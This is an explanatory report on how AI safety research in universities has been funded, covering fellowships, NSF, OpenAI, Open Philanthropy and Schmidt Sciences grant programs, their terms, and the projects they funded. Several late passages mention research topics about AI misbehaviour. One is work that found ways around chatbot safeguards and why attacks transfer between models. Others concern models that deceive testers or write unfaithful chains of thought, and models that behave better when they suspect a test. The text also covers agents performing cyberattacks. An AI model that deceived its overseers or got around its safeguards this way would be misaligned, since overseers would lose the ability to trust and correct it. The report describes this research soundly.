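The institute gives no total for its doctoral fellowships, which are named for Buterin. After subtracting Open Philanthropy's half of the cost of five fellowships, the institute's cost for 17 fellows would be about $4.4 million at $306,000 each, or about $7.3 million at $500,000 each. Either total is only 1 or 2 percent of the roughly $500 million that Buterin recalled the institute getting for the tokens he gave it.

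The stipend has also lost value. Open Philanthropy offered $40,000 in its 2019 round, and the institute still offered $40,000 in the round that closed in November 2025. Georgia Tech tells professors to budget $5,500 more than that for a stipend in 2031–32, just after a fellow who started in 2026 would have finished. If a university sets a minimum stipend above $40,000, the adviser will usually have to pay the difference.

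### A fellowship compared with a professor's grant

Universities often pay only a small share of academic researchers' salaries, sometimes 5 to 10 percent, and research grants, mostly federal, cover the rest, according to Fortune (2025). Doctoral students depend on those grants too, which limits what they can work on. If a professor's grant is for medical imaging, a student in that laboratory who becomes interested in deceptive AI systems has to persuade the professor to apply for another grant, move to a different laboratory, or do the work on the side.

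A fellowship makes this much easier. The student costs the professor almost nothing, so the professor can agree to a topic that no existing grant covers. The money also lasts about as long as a doctorate, unlike the two-year awards of the 2021 call.

Fellows have limited freedom to choose an adviser. They must get into a doctoral program, and the faculty decide whom to admit. The institute also requires the adviser to confirm that they will support the student's safety research, and a fellow who changes advisers needs a new confirmation. This protects the student from a professor who openly objects to the topic, but it is weak evidence of further support, because a professor who can have a good student without having to fund them has every reason to say yes. The same professor may later steer the student towards papers that a conference is likely to accept. That could be a serious problem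 for anyone attempting the most speculative alignment research, which might produce nothing publishable for years.

Fellows also have limited computing. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, $10,000 pays for one GPU running continuously for five and a half months, with nothing left for travel. For bigger experiments, the fellow needs the laboratory's machines, which the professor probably obtained for another project.

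It is also hard to say how much safety research the fellowships added. When Open Philanthropy chose a student who already had funding, the fellowship freed money that the professor, the university or another funder could spend on someone else, perhaps on a subject unrelated to safety. The institute's requirement that existing students lack other money for safety work addresses this fairly well, but it does not help with incoming students. Strong applicants to Berkeley or Stanford normally get a funding offer with their admission, so many fellows would have done a doctorate anyway. The fellowship gave them some independence in choosing their topic, and only those who used it to do something different added to the field.

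### Where the fellows went

Neither funder appears to have published a full account of what its fellows did next. The better-known Open Phil AI Fellows went into industry, nonprofits and academia. Gomez co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, in 2019, the year he received the fellowship. Brown and Collin Burns (class of 2021) went to OpenAI, and Ethan Perez (2020) went to Anthropic to work on safety. Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety and Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, both nonprofit research organizations. Aditi Raghunathan (2018) became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, and Peter Henderson (2020) became one at Princeton. Chris Maddison (2018) moved from Oxford to the University of Toronto, where by 2020 he was helping to supervise another fellow, Dami Choi, according to Open Philanthropy.

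These are some of the most successful fellows, so their careers reveal little about how many of the 41 stayed in safety research. It is also unclear whether the fellowship changed their careers, because Open Philanthropy chose people who were already doing very well. Before their fellowships, Maddison had been a founding member of the team behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, and Brown had beaten the poker professionals.

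The Future of Life Institute lists publications for five of its 17 doctoral fellows. Jin, an assistant professor at Toronto, has advanced furthest in academia, and the institute lists eleven papers from her laboratory. Several are clearly about safety, including one on how fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of data, can weaken a model's safeguards. Others, such as a study of how content moderation differs between countries, are harder to fit to the institute's definition. The list may include everything the laboratory counts as safety research, regardless of who funded it. One paper appeared at a conference in 2022, so Jin had probably started it before her fellowship.

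Chen, Anwar and Stephen Casper, three of the fellows from 2022, helped write a 2023 paper on the limitations of training AI systems with human feedback while studying in Zurich, Cambridge and Massachusetts. The institute holds events so that fellows can meet, and one would hope for joint papers as a result, but students who share such a specific interest could easily have found each other without help.

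### The promise to donate half of one's pay

Anyone who accepts a Buterin fellowship must now confirm that they know the institute's view on working for certain AI companies. The institute considers it "a net negative for humanity" for a fellow to join a company that is racing to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) and is not pushing for strong, binding regulation, even if the fellow joins its safety team. The institute names five companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Fellows must also agree that if they take a job at such a company within two years of completing the fellowship, they will donate half of their gross pay each month, including half of any bonuses or stock options, to a charity that they and the institute both accept.

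The same condition applies to the institute's postdoctoral fellows, who receive $80,000 a year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*. The condition is not listed in the terms of the institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*, which offers the same funding to students doing policy research.

The institute does not say when it added the condition. Notices of the 2021 round do not mention it, and neither do descriptions of the round that closed to doctoral students in November 2023. The list of companies includes xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. The institute therefore probably added the condition between the end of 2023 and the round that closed in November 2025. If so, the twelve fellows it lists for 2022 to 2024 received their fellowships without it.

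The institute says it set the condition because it wants a community of safety researchers who are free from financial conflicts of interest, which is a reasonable aim for a charity. A student who hopes to work at OpenAI has some reason to be careful about publishing research that embarrasses the company, and the condition makes that job much less attractive. Without it, the institute could spend $300,000 or more training someone who then goes to work for a company it considers dangerous. The condition does not forbid taking the job, and it lapses after two years. Applicants know about it in advance and can turn the fellowship down.

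Much of the objection to the condition is that the institute may be wrong about safety teams. Companies have the largest models and far more computing power than any university, and some safety research is very difficult without these resources. If a good researcher at Anthropic makes its models safer, and Anthropic would have built them anyway, then discouraging that researcher from joining does harm. The institute would reply that safety teams help companies recruit staff and reassure governments, and so help them race. The disagreement is mainly about which effect is larger, and nobody has good evidence on the size of either. Open Philanthropy's fellowship had no similar condition, and several of its fellows went to work at these companies.

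Even someone who shares the institute's view of the companies might object to how the condition works. It is likely to put off the students with the best prospects in industry, who can usually get other support for a doctorate, and has no effect on those who never expected an offer from OpenAI. A new student also cannot know which companies will count in five years, since a company may change its position on regulation. Employees of private companies often cannot transfer their shares freely, so donating half of them could be awkward. The two-year limit also gives fellows an incentive to take a two-year postdoctoral position first, since they can then join a company and keep all their shares.

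The wording applies to jobs taken within two years of "completing" a fellowship, so it is unclear what happens to someone who abandons the doctorate to join a company. Internships during the doctorate do not seem to count, although companies often hire students through internships. The institute also does not explain how long former fellows would have to keep donating, or how it would check that they were.

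It is too early to tell whether the condition has changed where anyone works. Probably at most five fellows, those of 2025 and 2026, accepted it when they won their places, and they are still near the start of their doctorates. The number of new fellows did not fall, but it was already so low that it had little room to fall. Without application figures, there is no way to know who decided not to apply.

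### How the two programs stopped

Open Philanthropy lists no class of fellows after 2022 and gives no reason for stopping. It continued to fund doctoral students in other ways, such as a 2023 grant for two of Elad Hazan's students at Princeton, and professors could hire students with money from the 2021 call. The workload may explain the change, though this is a guess. Staff handled 397 applications to choose five fellows in 2021, while a single $1 million grant to a professor could support several students. Funding students through professors also let the professors choose the students and, to a large extent, the topics.

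OpenAI also briefly offered a fellowship for graduate students. Of the two older programs, only the Buterin fellowship kept choosing new fellows from 2023 on, two or three a year.

The Future of Life Institute is not taking applications in fall 2026 for any of its fellowships, including those for technical doctoral students, postdocs and governance students, according to the institute's *Fellowships*. The institute says it is using the pause to reassess the program's direction and has no timeline for reopening. Unless it reopens applications, students who hope to begin a doctorate in fall 2027 will need support from their university, a professor's grant or another fellowship.

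## Programs between the two open calls, 2022 to 2024

Open Philanthropy's first open call closed in January 2022, and its $40 million call opened in February 2025. In the three years in between, academics could seek AI safety funding from a cryptocurrency fund, a federal agency and an AI company. Open Philanthropy also ran a narrower call for tests of AI agents.

### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund launched publicly in late February 2022 (Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022, *Future Fund June 2022 Update*). It belonged to the charitable foundation of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and funded AI work and other projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, had just helped run Open Philanthropy's 2021 call.

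In 2022, the Future Fund wanted to run "bold and decisive tests of new funding models" and began with an open call and regranting. In regranting, the fund let people outside its staff recommend grants from a budget, so a professor who knew one of them could get money without entering a competition. By 1 July, about four months after the launch, the fund had published its first lists of grants and regrants.

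One regrant went to Olle Häggström, a professor at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Another, for $490,000, went to the ML Safety Scholars Program, which planned to teach machine learning and safety to as many as 100 students over nine weeks. The fund's lists mixed academics with nonprofits and private individuals, so it is hard to tell how much universities received.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The FTX Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. A professor who had relied on one of these grants to hire a student had to find the salary elsewhere. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply to it instead.

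Academics who had already received their money risked having to return it. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's managers try to recover gifts it made while insolvent in the two years before its bankruptcy filing, even from recipients who did nothing wrong. The Future Fund was less than nine months old, so all its grants fell within that period. In December 2022, FTX's new managers asked recipients to return contributions voluntarily and reserved the right to sue.

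It is unclear how many university laboratories were asked to return FTX money, or how many returned any. Professors were generally safer than independent researchers, because their universities held the grants and had lawyers. An independent researcher might have owed money already spent on rent. But a cautious university could also have frozen the rest of a grant until its lawyers knew whether FTX would demand it back, which would have been nearly as bad for the laboratory as losing the money.

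### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The National Science Foundation's program was much slower and more stable. NSF opened it in February 2023, after about a year of negotiation, with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners. The planned budget was $10 million in each of two fiscal years, according to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million, which probably included Good Ventures' share. If so, the government contributed three times as much as the two partners combined.

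American universities and nonprofit research organizations could apply to NSF for a "foundation" award of up to $800,000 over three years or a "synergy" award of up to $1.5 million over four. At each of the two deadlines, 26 May 2023 and 16 January 2024, NSF expected to make up to five foundation awards and four synergy awards, worth at most $10 million in total.

The program had no expression-of-interest stage. Applicants wrote a project description of up to 15 pages, compared with two to five in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. The description had to include four sections. Applicants had to describe the parts of the system that learn from data, explain in plain language what it would mean for the whole system to be safe, state the conditions under which it would be safe, and plan tests to check that it was. For a synergy project, the tests had to include experiments on a real system. NSF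 returned proposals without review if any of the four sections was missing.

NSF wanted research on keeping systems reliable in extreme or unfamiliar conditions, detecting when they behave abnormally, and working out what happens inside them. It excluded work on defending systems against attackers and projects that would improve safety mainly by making a system more accurate at its ordinary task. Its list of undesirable behaviors included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which closely resembles one of the failures Bergal and Beckstead described in 2021.

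A program officer, a scientist or engineer at NSF, managed each proposal's review, usually with three to ten outside experts. Reviewers judged what the project could add to knowledge, how it could benefit society, and how good the four compulsory sections were. The officer then made a recommendation to a division director. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the process and read proposals and unsigned reviews, but NSF made the decisions. Employees of the two funders could not take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support.

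NSF (2023) announced the first awards on 31 October 2023, five months after the deadline. The awards totaled $10.9 million for 11 projects, about $1 million each. This was slightly more money and two more projects than planned. Fifteen institutions took part, including Princeton, Wisconsin, Nebraska and South Carolina.

Most of the projects concerned machines that act in the physical world. A team at Virginia planned to test self-driving car software in rare but realistic situations that might make it fail, then use the failures to improve it. Virginia Tech and Berkeley worked on power systems, and Princeton worked on software that watches a robot and intervenes when necessary. Judging by NSF's summaries, only two of the 11 projects were mainly about generative AI. The Harvard project was about theoretical assurances that systems such as ChatGPT will behave as intended. The other, at UCLA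 and Illinois, was about checking and enforcing constraints on such systems' output.

The University of Pennsylvania won an award of each size. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) described the smaller project, which Nikolai Matni and George Pappas planned to test on a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue setting. They would train the robot in many varied environments, including the worst conditions they could anticipate. Once the robot was working, it would try to recognize situations outside its training and balance staying safe against learning more about them. The researchers would then use the new data to redesign the robot.

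Matni and Pappas also wanted a theory of which data matter most for safety. A robot learns little from another hour of walking on flat ground, but it can learn a good deal from a single slip on oil about how to avoid another. This is clearly safety research, and Matni hoped the methods would apply to many kinds of system. Whether they would help with a language model that deliberately misleads its testers is much less certain.

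The second round funded at least one project closer to that problem. Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at Illinois received $800,000 for methods of monitoring, improving and certifying the safety of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots (Adams, *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*, September 2024). A second Illinois team, led by Hanghang Tong and Jingrui He, received $800,000 for work on neural networks that process graphs, meaning data about how things are connected. *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks* (Adams, 2024) attributes this grant to NSF's "AI-Safety program", which is probably the same program.

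Kyriakos Vamvoudakis received $400,000 for research combining two ways a machine can learn to make decisions, according to Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*. Georgia Tech was not on the first list, so this was probably another second-round award.

### What a philanthropist gets from paying through NSF

With $15 million in federal money from NSF, Open Philanthropy could help create a $20 million program for a quarter of the cost, without hiring anyone to read proposals. How much funding this added to the field depends on what NSF would have done otherwise. If NSF would have spent its share on similar research anyway, Open Philanthropy's contribution added only $5 million. But without a private partner, NSF might have had no program of this kind.

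NSF also has a standing among engineers that a private foundation lacks. A young professor can cite an NSF award when applying for tenure, and colleagues will understand that outside experts approved the project. NSF required recipients to budget for an annual meeting and encouraged their students to attend, which could help people in robotics, control theory and machine learning see themselves as part of one field. NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, used the first awards to tell AI researchers that the agency considers safety "paramount".

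In exchange, Open Philanthropy gave up the choice of projects. When its own staff reviewed the 2021 applications, they looked for a convincing account of how the research could help prevent power-seeking AI. NSF's reviewers judged general scientific merit and whether applicants could state precisely what safety meant for their system. Safety is easier to define precisely for a robot in a known environment than for a language model used for almost anything, which may be one reason so many of the first awards went to research on robots and vehicles. Someone who values robot safety will consider this a success, but a funder mainly concerned about human extinction probably got less research relevant to that concern per dollar than from its own call.

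The NSF program also paid more overhead, because NSF set no special limit and universities could charge their negotiated rates. At the Texas rate, about $1.6 million of a $5 million contribution would go to overhead, compared with about $450,000 under the 10 percent limit in Open Philanthropy's 2021 draft form. Foreign universities could not apply, although four of the 2021 recipients worked outside the United States.

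### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

In December 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for outside work on what it called superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company already had its own team working on the problem. It ran the grant program in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the co-founder of Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI did not disclose his share of the funding in its announcement, but it may have been half or more. Aschenbrenner, who wrote about the program in *Superalignment Fast Grants*, had worked at the Future Fund before it collapsed and was now on OpenAI's team.

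Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could request between $100,000 and $2 million, according to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*. Applicants did not need experience in alignment research. Applications were due by 18 February 2024, and OpenAI promised a reply within four weeks of the deadline.

OpenAI was especially interested in weak-to-strong generalization, which is how a strong model behaves when it learns from a weaker supervisor. People would be the weaker supervisor if they had to oversee a superhuman system. The company also wanted research on interpretability, including whether someone could build a lie detector for AI, and on using AI systems to help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. These subjects overlap heavily with the 2021 call, but OpenAI was building models as well as funding the research.

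OpenAI offered graduate students a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. The stipend was almost twice what Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute paid their fellows, and the research money was seven and a half times theirs. At $2.50 an hour per GPU, $75,000 would rent three GPUs for a year with some money left over. OpenAI hoped to pay the computing money directly to students, so that universities would not decide how to use it. The drawback was that the fellowship lasted only a year. OpenAI said it hoped to extend the program if it went well, but a student in the second year of a doctorate could not rely on that.

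OpenAI asked professors who received grants to send a brief email every quarter and make their results public at the end. OpenAI said it limited universities' indirect costs to 10 percent of direct costs and could pay some longer grants one year at a time, after a quick review of progress.

One recipient was a group at Oxford led by Philip Torr, a computer vision expert. The grant would pay for a doctoral student, Constantin Venhoff, to study the internal reasoning of language models. The proposal was based mainly on Venhoff's own research plan, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024). Fewer than 2 percent of applications succeeded. If grants averaged $200,000, the fund would have paid for 50, and OpenAI would have received more than 2,500 applications. The program was open to anyone, so many applicants may have known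 little about the subject, but the number suggests that many people would work on alignment if they were paid to.

The average grant size is uncertain. Kindora, a directory of funders, reports a median grant of $110,000 from OpenAI's nonprofit, with a few awards between $500,000 and $1 million. But those figures include grants for other subjects, such as journalism ethics and democratic input into AI.

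### After the team dissolved

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, left the company in May 2024, about two months after grant applicants were due to hear back, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The company apparently kept its commitments to at least some recipients. Oxford announced its grant in November 2024 and described the research as still about to begin. But recipients lost some of the non-financial support OpenAI had promised, which included office hours and a shared Slack workspace with its researchers, as the people who best understood the grants were leaving.

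No second round followed under the same name. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a new Safety Fellowship for outside researchers, running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. It lasts under five months, which is much too short to support a doctorate. OpenAI posted the announcement hours after The New Yorker reported on the closing of its safety teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). The timing may be a coincidence, since preparing a fellowship would normally take more than a few hours.

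### Can a company fund its own critics?

A professor whose student depends on OpenAI's money may be as wary of embarrassing the company as a student who hopes to work there, even if OpenAI never threatens anyone. Regular contact with OpenAI's staff is useful for the research but could make public criticism more awkward. Where OpenAI paid a grant one year at a time, the professor also had to keep the company satisfied to get the next payment.

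OpenAI could reply that it kept little control over the results. A quarterly email is less than Open Philanthropy asked of its 2021 recipients, and the requirement to publish makes unwelcome findings harder to suppress. Outside researchers may also notice problems that the company's staff have missed. Without funding from AI companies, there would also be less outside safety research.

This answers the concern about results fairly well, but not the one about topics. OpenAI chose both the research directions and the recipients, and it started from the view that aligning superhuman AI is a solvable technical problem. It welcomed work on tests and on resistance to attack, which could well have embarrassed the company. But a professor who wanted to study whether anyone should build superhuman AI at all would have had trouble fitting that into the program. Most recipients were therefore unlikely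 to be critics of OpenAI in the first place. The larger risk is probably that company money draws a small number of academics toward the problems the company most wants solved.

OpenAI's later support for a British government program partly addresses this concern. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million available for alignment research through the Alignment Project, according to UK AISI, the government institute that runs it. More than 800 applicants entered the first round. The institute's staff shortlisted 101 proposals, outside experts and a moderation board assessed them, and 60 won funding. A professor with one of these grants has much less reason to worry about OpenAI's opinion, because OpenAI supplied only about a fifth of the money and the institute ran the selection.

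### Open Philanthropy's call for benchmarks of AI agents

Open Philanthropy opened its own new call in November 2023, for benchmarks that measure what AI agents can do. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, and an agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out the actions the model chooses, for example in a web browser, and reports the results back to it. The main purpose was to settle a disagreement among experts. Some thought agents would outperform people at almost all professional work within five to twenty years, others thought agents would soon reach fundamental limits, and no one could tell from existing benchmarks who was right.

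Ajeya Cotra, who had written about human feedback for the 2021 call, led this one. Open Philanthropy expected to make grants of $300,000 to $3 million, lasting from six months to two years. Academics, nonprofits, independent researchers and companies could apply. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy assessed applications as they arrived.

Each project had to produce a set of tasks and report at least one agent's results on them. Open Philanthropy preferred tasks from real professions, because it is hard to know what a high video game score implies about the economy. It wanted the hardest tasks to take a human expert at least a few hours, so that even a skeptic would find success meaningful. It also wanted scores to rise gradually as agents improved, because a benchmark that every agent fails until one suddenly passes gives little warning. Researchers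 could achieve this by awarding partial credit or including a range of easier tasks.

Carnegie Mellon received $547,452 for a benchmark led by Graham Neubig. It would test agents on web-based tasks from the work of software engineers, managers and accountants. The project fits the call well because many people do these jobs and much of the work already happens on a computer. Princeton received $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan.

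By July 2024, Open Philanthropy had made $25 million in grants through the call and closed it. That total is about 50% more than the latest total for the 2021 call, though these two universities account for only $1.6 million of it. A companion call for research on the effects of language models had closed in May after $2 million in grants, according to Coefficient Giving.

It is debatable how much of this was safety research. Open Philanthropy excluded projects on whether agents refuse harmful requests, and on their alignment or values, which would have ruled out many of the 2021 recipients' subjects. It wanted to measure how competent agents were. Such measurements can help governments and companies decide which precautions they need, but a benchmark also gives developers a target. A good test of accounting, for example, would be very useful to someone who wants to sell an AI accountant.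 The concern had some basis, since Narasimhan's own research was on building better agents.

Open Philanthropy considered the danger of speeding up AI before it opened the call and decided that the benefits were greater. This seems reasonable for commercially valuable tasks, since companies already had a strong incentive to measure and improve AI performance on them, whereas outsiders had few good ways to track their progress. The case is less clear for tests of whether agents can speed up AI research itself, which the call also invited.

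According to its *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, Open Philanthropy opened a successor call in February 2025, offering grants of $200,000 to $5 million, and closed it on 1 April. The new call also covered research on how to evaluate AI systems well and on giving outsiders better access to them.

### Speed, size and who decides

| Program | Money | Usual size of an award | Speed | Who chose |
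|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund | Unclear for academics | Varied | First lists about four months after launch | Staff and regrantors |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million planned | Up to $1.5 million | Five months from first deadline to awards | NSF, after outside review |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million | $100,000 to $2 million; $150,000 for students | Reply promised four weeks after deadline | OpenAI |
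| Agent benchmarks | $25 million | $300,000 to $3 million | Assessed as applications arrived | Open Philanthropy's staff |

American doctoral programs usually make their offers in the spring, so a professor who heard from OpenAI in mid-March could still have recruited a student for that fall. NSF made its first awards at the end of October, and a winner who needed a new student would probably have had to wait until the following fall, well over a year after applying.

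NSF's larger awards could run for four years, enough to fund most of a dissertation, while the benchmark grants lasted at most two years and OpenAI's fellowship lasted one.

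## Schmidt Sciences' safety programs, 2022 to 2026

Schmidt Sciences first funded technical safety research through AI2050, a broader fellowship that began in 2022 under Schmidt Futures. In autumn 2024 it ran the first open call of a separate safety program, AI Safety Science, later renamed Science of Trustworthy AI. Two more calls followed, in March 2025 and early 2026. The maximum request per project rose from $500,000 in the 2025 call to more than $5 million in the 2026 call.

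### AI2050

AI2050 asks fellows to imagine that AI has been hugely beneficial by 2050, then work on something that would help bring that about. In November 2025, 28 scholars became eligible for more than $18 million over three years, according to Schmidt Sciences (2025). The average is about $640,000 each, though the seven senior fellows may well get more than the 21 early-career ones. The previous group of 25 shared up to $12 million over two years, according to the ASSET Center's *Schmidt Sciences to Award $12 Million to Advance Research on Beneficial AI*. The average fellowship grew by about a third, but only because it lasts longer. The amount per year fell slightly, from about $240,000 to $214,000.

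Safety is only one of the program's subjects. Eric Schmidt called AI "underhyped" when he announced the 2025 fellows. Several of the senior fellows are trying to make AI more useful to other fields. One at the University of Toronto is building an AI chemist, and Philip Torr, whose Oxford group had a superalignment grant from OpenAI, is working on a system that can reason about history. Dawn Song's work at Berkeley is closer to safety. She is developing AI tools that write code along with mathematical proofs that the code is correct and secure. An earlier senior fellow, Roger Grosse, tries to understand machine learning models better to make them safer, according to the University of Toronto's *Roger Grosse and Florian Shkurti awarded fellowships from Schmidt Sciences*.

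Stuart Russell, Dan Hendrycks and Dylan Hadfield-Menell have also been AI2050 fellows, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees*. Open Philanthropy has also supported all three, so AI2050 added to their funding rather than bringing them into the field.

The program had 99 fellows by November 2025. Another 28 joined in 2026, six of them senior, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. Three of the new early-career fellows are at Carnegie Mellon (Kohlhaas, 2026, *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows*). Without a breakdown by subject, nobody outside Schmidt Sciences can say how much of the money has paid for safety research, and it would be a mistake to count all of it as safety funding.

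### The SAFE-AI call

Schmidt Sciences named its first safety call SAFE-AI, short for "Safety Assurance through Fundamental Science in Emerging AI". It wanted concrete methods for testing and evaluating large language models, a better understanding of how testing methods relate to each other, and a larger academic safety community. Jean-Charles (2024) advertised the call to computer scientists in *Call for Proposals* on 31 October, eight days before the deadline, though Schmidt Sciences may have opened it earlier.

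Proposals had to build on the applicants' existing work, which Open Philanthropy's 2021 call had not required. This condition made a quick application possible and lowered the risk of funding work the applicants could not do. It also favored people who already studied how language models fail.

On 11 February 2025, three months after the deadline, Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million for 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each and roughly half the average for the 2021 call. At the Texas prices, with overhead at 10 percent of direct costs, $370,000 pays for one doctoral student for five years or two for two and a half. Some projects received more. Huan Sun, Yu Su and Zhiqiang Lin at Ohio State shared a $500,000 grant for AI safety research, according to TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026), a summary of a funding seminar there.

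Granted AI, a grant-search website, reproduces what appears to be the list of recipients for 25 of the 27 projects. Universities or academic institutes lead 23 of these. The other two are led by the nonprofits Atlas Computing and FAR.AI, which is working with a researcher at American University and MIT. All the listed institutions are in North America or Western Europe. David Krueger and Daniel Kang had already received money from Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, and Graham Neubig and Karthik Narasimhan from its call for agent benchmarks. Schmidt Sciences evidently found qualified applicants easily, but some of the laboratories it funded were ones that another funder had already drawn into the field.

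Twelve of the 27 project titles in Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* mention agents or multi-agent systems. Other projects examine whether tests can be trusted. Two of these deal with contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions, or similar ones, during training. A contaminated model can score well by remembering the answers, so passing a safety test this way is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

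### Three of the 27 projects

Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, is studying why an attack developed for one AI model often works on others, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*. Research he was involved in found ways around the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard in 2023. Because attacks often transfer, an attacker can perfect one on a freely available model, whose internal workings anyone can examine, and then try it on a commercial model. If models share weaknesses because they learned from similar data, a company may be unable to remove them without training differently from the start. If the weaknesses come from safeguards added after that training, companies could fix them with much less work.

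Kang's project at the University of Illinois is more practical. He planned to build benchmarks that measure how well AI agents can carry out complex cyberattacks. A company could use the results to decide when a new model needs tighter restrictions, and a government could use them to track how quickly the danger is growing. As with Open Philanthropy's agent benchmarks, a good test could also help someone build a better attacker. But not measuring this ability seems riskier here, because criminals can see whether an attack worked without an academic benchmark.

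Bo Li, also at Illinois, planned a virtual environment in which algorithms attack AI systems and agents to find their faults. According to the University of Illinois, she wanted to learn how much access to a model different levels of evaluation require. Outside testers can often only send a model text and read its replies, while its developer can also look inside it and train it further. Regulators who rely on outside tests need to demand more access from companies if text access misses serious faults that fuller access reveals. If it misses little, companies can submit to useful testing without handing over their models.

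Schmidt Sciences credits two papers from mid-2026 to its safety program in *Scientific Outputs*. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, from June, is on a subject close to Kang's. Computer worms are programs that spread themselves between machines, and adaptive ones could presumably change their methods as they met new defenses. *Item Response Scaling Laws*, from May, uses item response theory to estimate how models improve as they grow, which could make such estimates cheaper. In educational testing, examiners use the theory to estimate each question's difficulty together with each student's ability, so a short test can provide much of the information a long one would.

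Both papers are the kind of research SAFE-AI was meant to produce. But Schmidt Sciences credits them to the program as a whole, so either could have come from the 2025 call instead. It also presents the list as a selection, so two papers are not a fair measure of what 27 projects achieved.

### The 2025 call on reasoning models

The next call was narrower, focusing on reasoning models. These models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering, and usually do better on hard problems when they can reason for longer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples. Schmidt Sciences calls this approach the inference-time compute paradigm because the extra computing happens when someone uses the model (inference) rather than during training. It expected such models to fail in new ways but also to offer new opportunities for safeguards.

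Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) let researchers request up to $500,000 for projects of 12 to 18 months. Applicants had to identify the most critical technical safety challenge or opportunity that reasoning models had created and explain how they would address it. Expressions of interest of up to 500 words, excluding references, were due on 30 April 2025, seven weeks after the call opened. Schmidt Sciences then planned to invite some applicants in May to submit full proposals with detailed plans and budgets.

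Schmidt Sciences left applicants to decide what mattered most, whereas in 2021 Open Philanthropy had established researchers write long descriptions of the work they wanted. A funder can learn a lot from hundreds of short answers, and a professor can write one in an afternoon. But every applicant has an incentive to describe their existing specialty as the most critical problem in the field, and a reviewer can't easily tell from 500 words who is right.

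Schmidt Sciences judged submissions on several criteria:

- how well the project fitted the scope of the call
- how well it fitted the basic research part of the program's agenda
- how likely it was to make a real difference to AI safety
- how novel it was
- the applicant's track record

It also invited researchers to try to replicate recently reported problems. Replications are useful, but they would probably have scored low on novelty.

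The call excluded policy research and guidelines for organizations. It also excluded tests that rely on people to evaluate or attack models, unless the project was about risks or opportunities specific to people using reasoning models. Research on alignment theory, catastrophic risks, training methods or formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets its specification) qualified only if it related to reasoning at inference time. Several SAFE-AI projects would probably have been ineligible.

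Schmidt Sciences also wanted teams that could start in the third quarter of 2025, and it let those it invited describe the staff and equipment they already had. A professor who heard in May had missed that spring's doctoral offers, and a student recruited the following spring would have arrived around the time a 12-month project was ending. The grants were therefore much better suited to paying a laboratory's existing students and postdocs than to adding new ones.

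### Awards from the 2025 call

Schmidt Sciences lists 20 featured projects from the call, and Granted AI's copy of an apparently different version of the list has one more, so the full number is uncertain. Twenty projects at the maximum would cost $10 million, but the true total is probably much lower. Aylin Caliskan at the University of Washington received $300,000, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026). Sachin Kumar at Ohio State received only $92,364 for work on safety at inference time, according to TDAI. At the Texas prices, Kumar's award would pay for one student for about 15 months, about the planned length of the project.

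At least five of the 20 titles concern whether people can read, trust or usefully monitor a model's chain of thought. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if the written steps really produced the answer. This emphasis is sensible because an overseer could check faithful steps for signs that the model was planning something harmful. But a model can also reach its answer another way and write down steps that merely look convincing. Vasilis Syrgkanis at Stanford and Andrew Ilyas at Carnegie Mellon are trying to narrow the gap between the written steps and how the model reached its answer, according to Stanford MS&E's *Vasilis Syrgkanis receives Schmidt Sciences Science of Trustworthy AI award*. Their grant almost certainly came from this call.

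Caliskan's project is about motivated reasoning, the human habit of arguing toward a conclusion one already favors. She wants to find out when, why and how language models do something similar. A model that does this could produce a long, careful argument that is no evidence for its conclusion, but a user who saw the argument might trust the conclusion more.

Another title refers to Hawthorne effects, named after studies of factory workers who supposedly changed their behavior because researchers were watching. Reasoning models may also behave better when they can tell they are being tested, a concern close to Rohin Shah's worry about the measurement projects in the 2021 call. Researchers have a new way to investigate this because a model may write in its chain of thought that it suspects a test, although a model that leaves the suspicion out would still be hard to catch.

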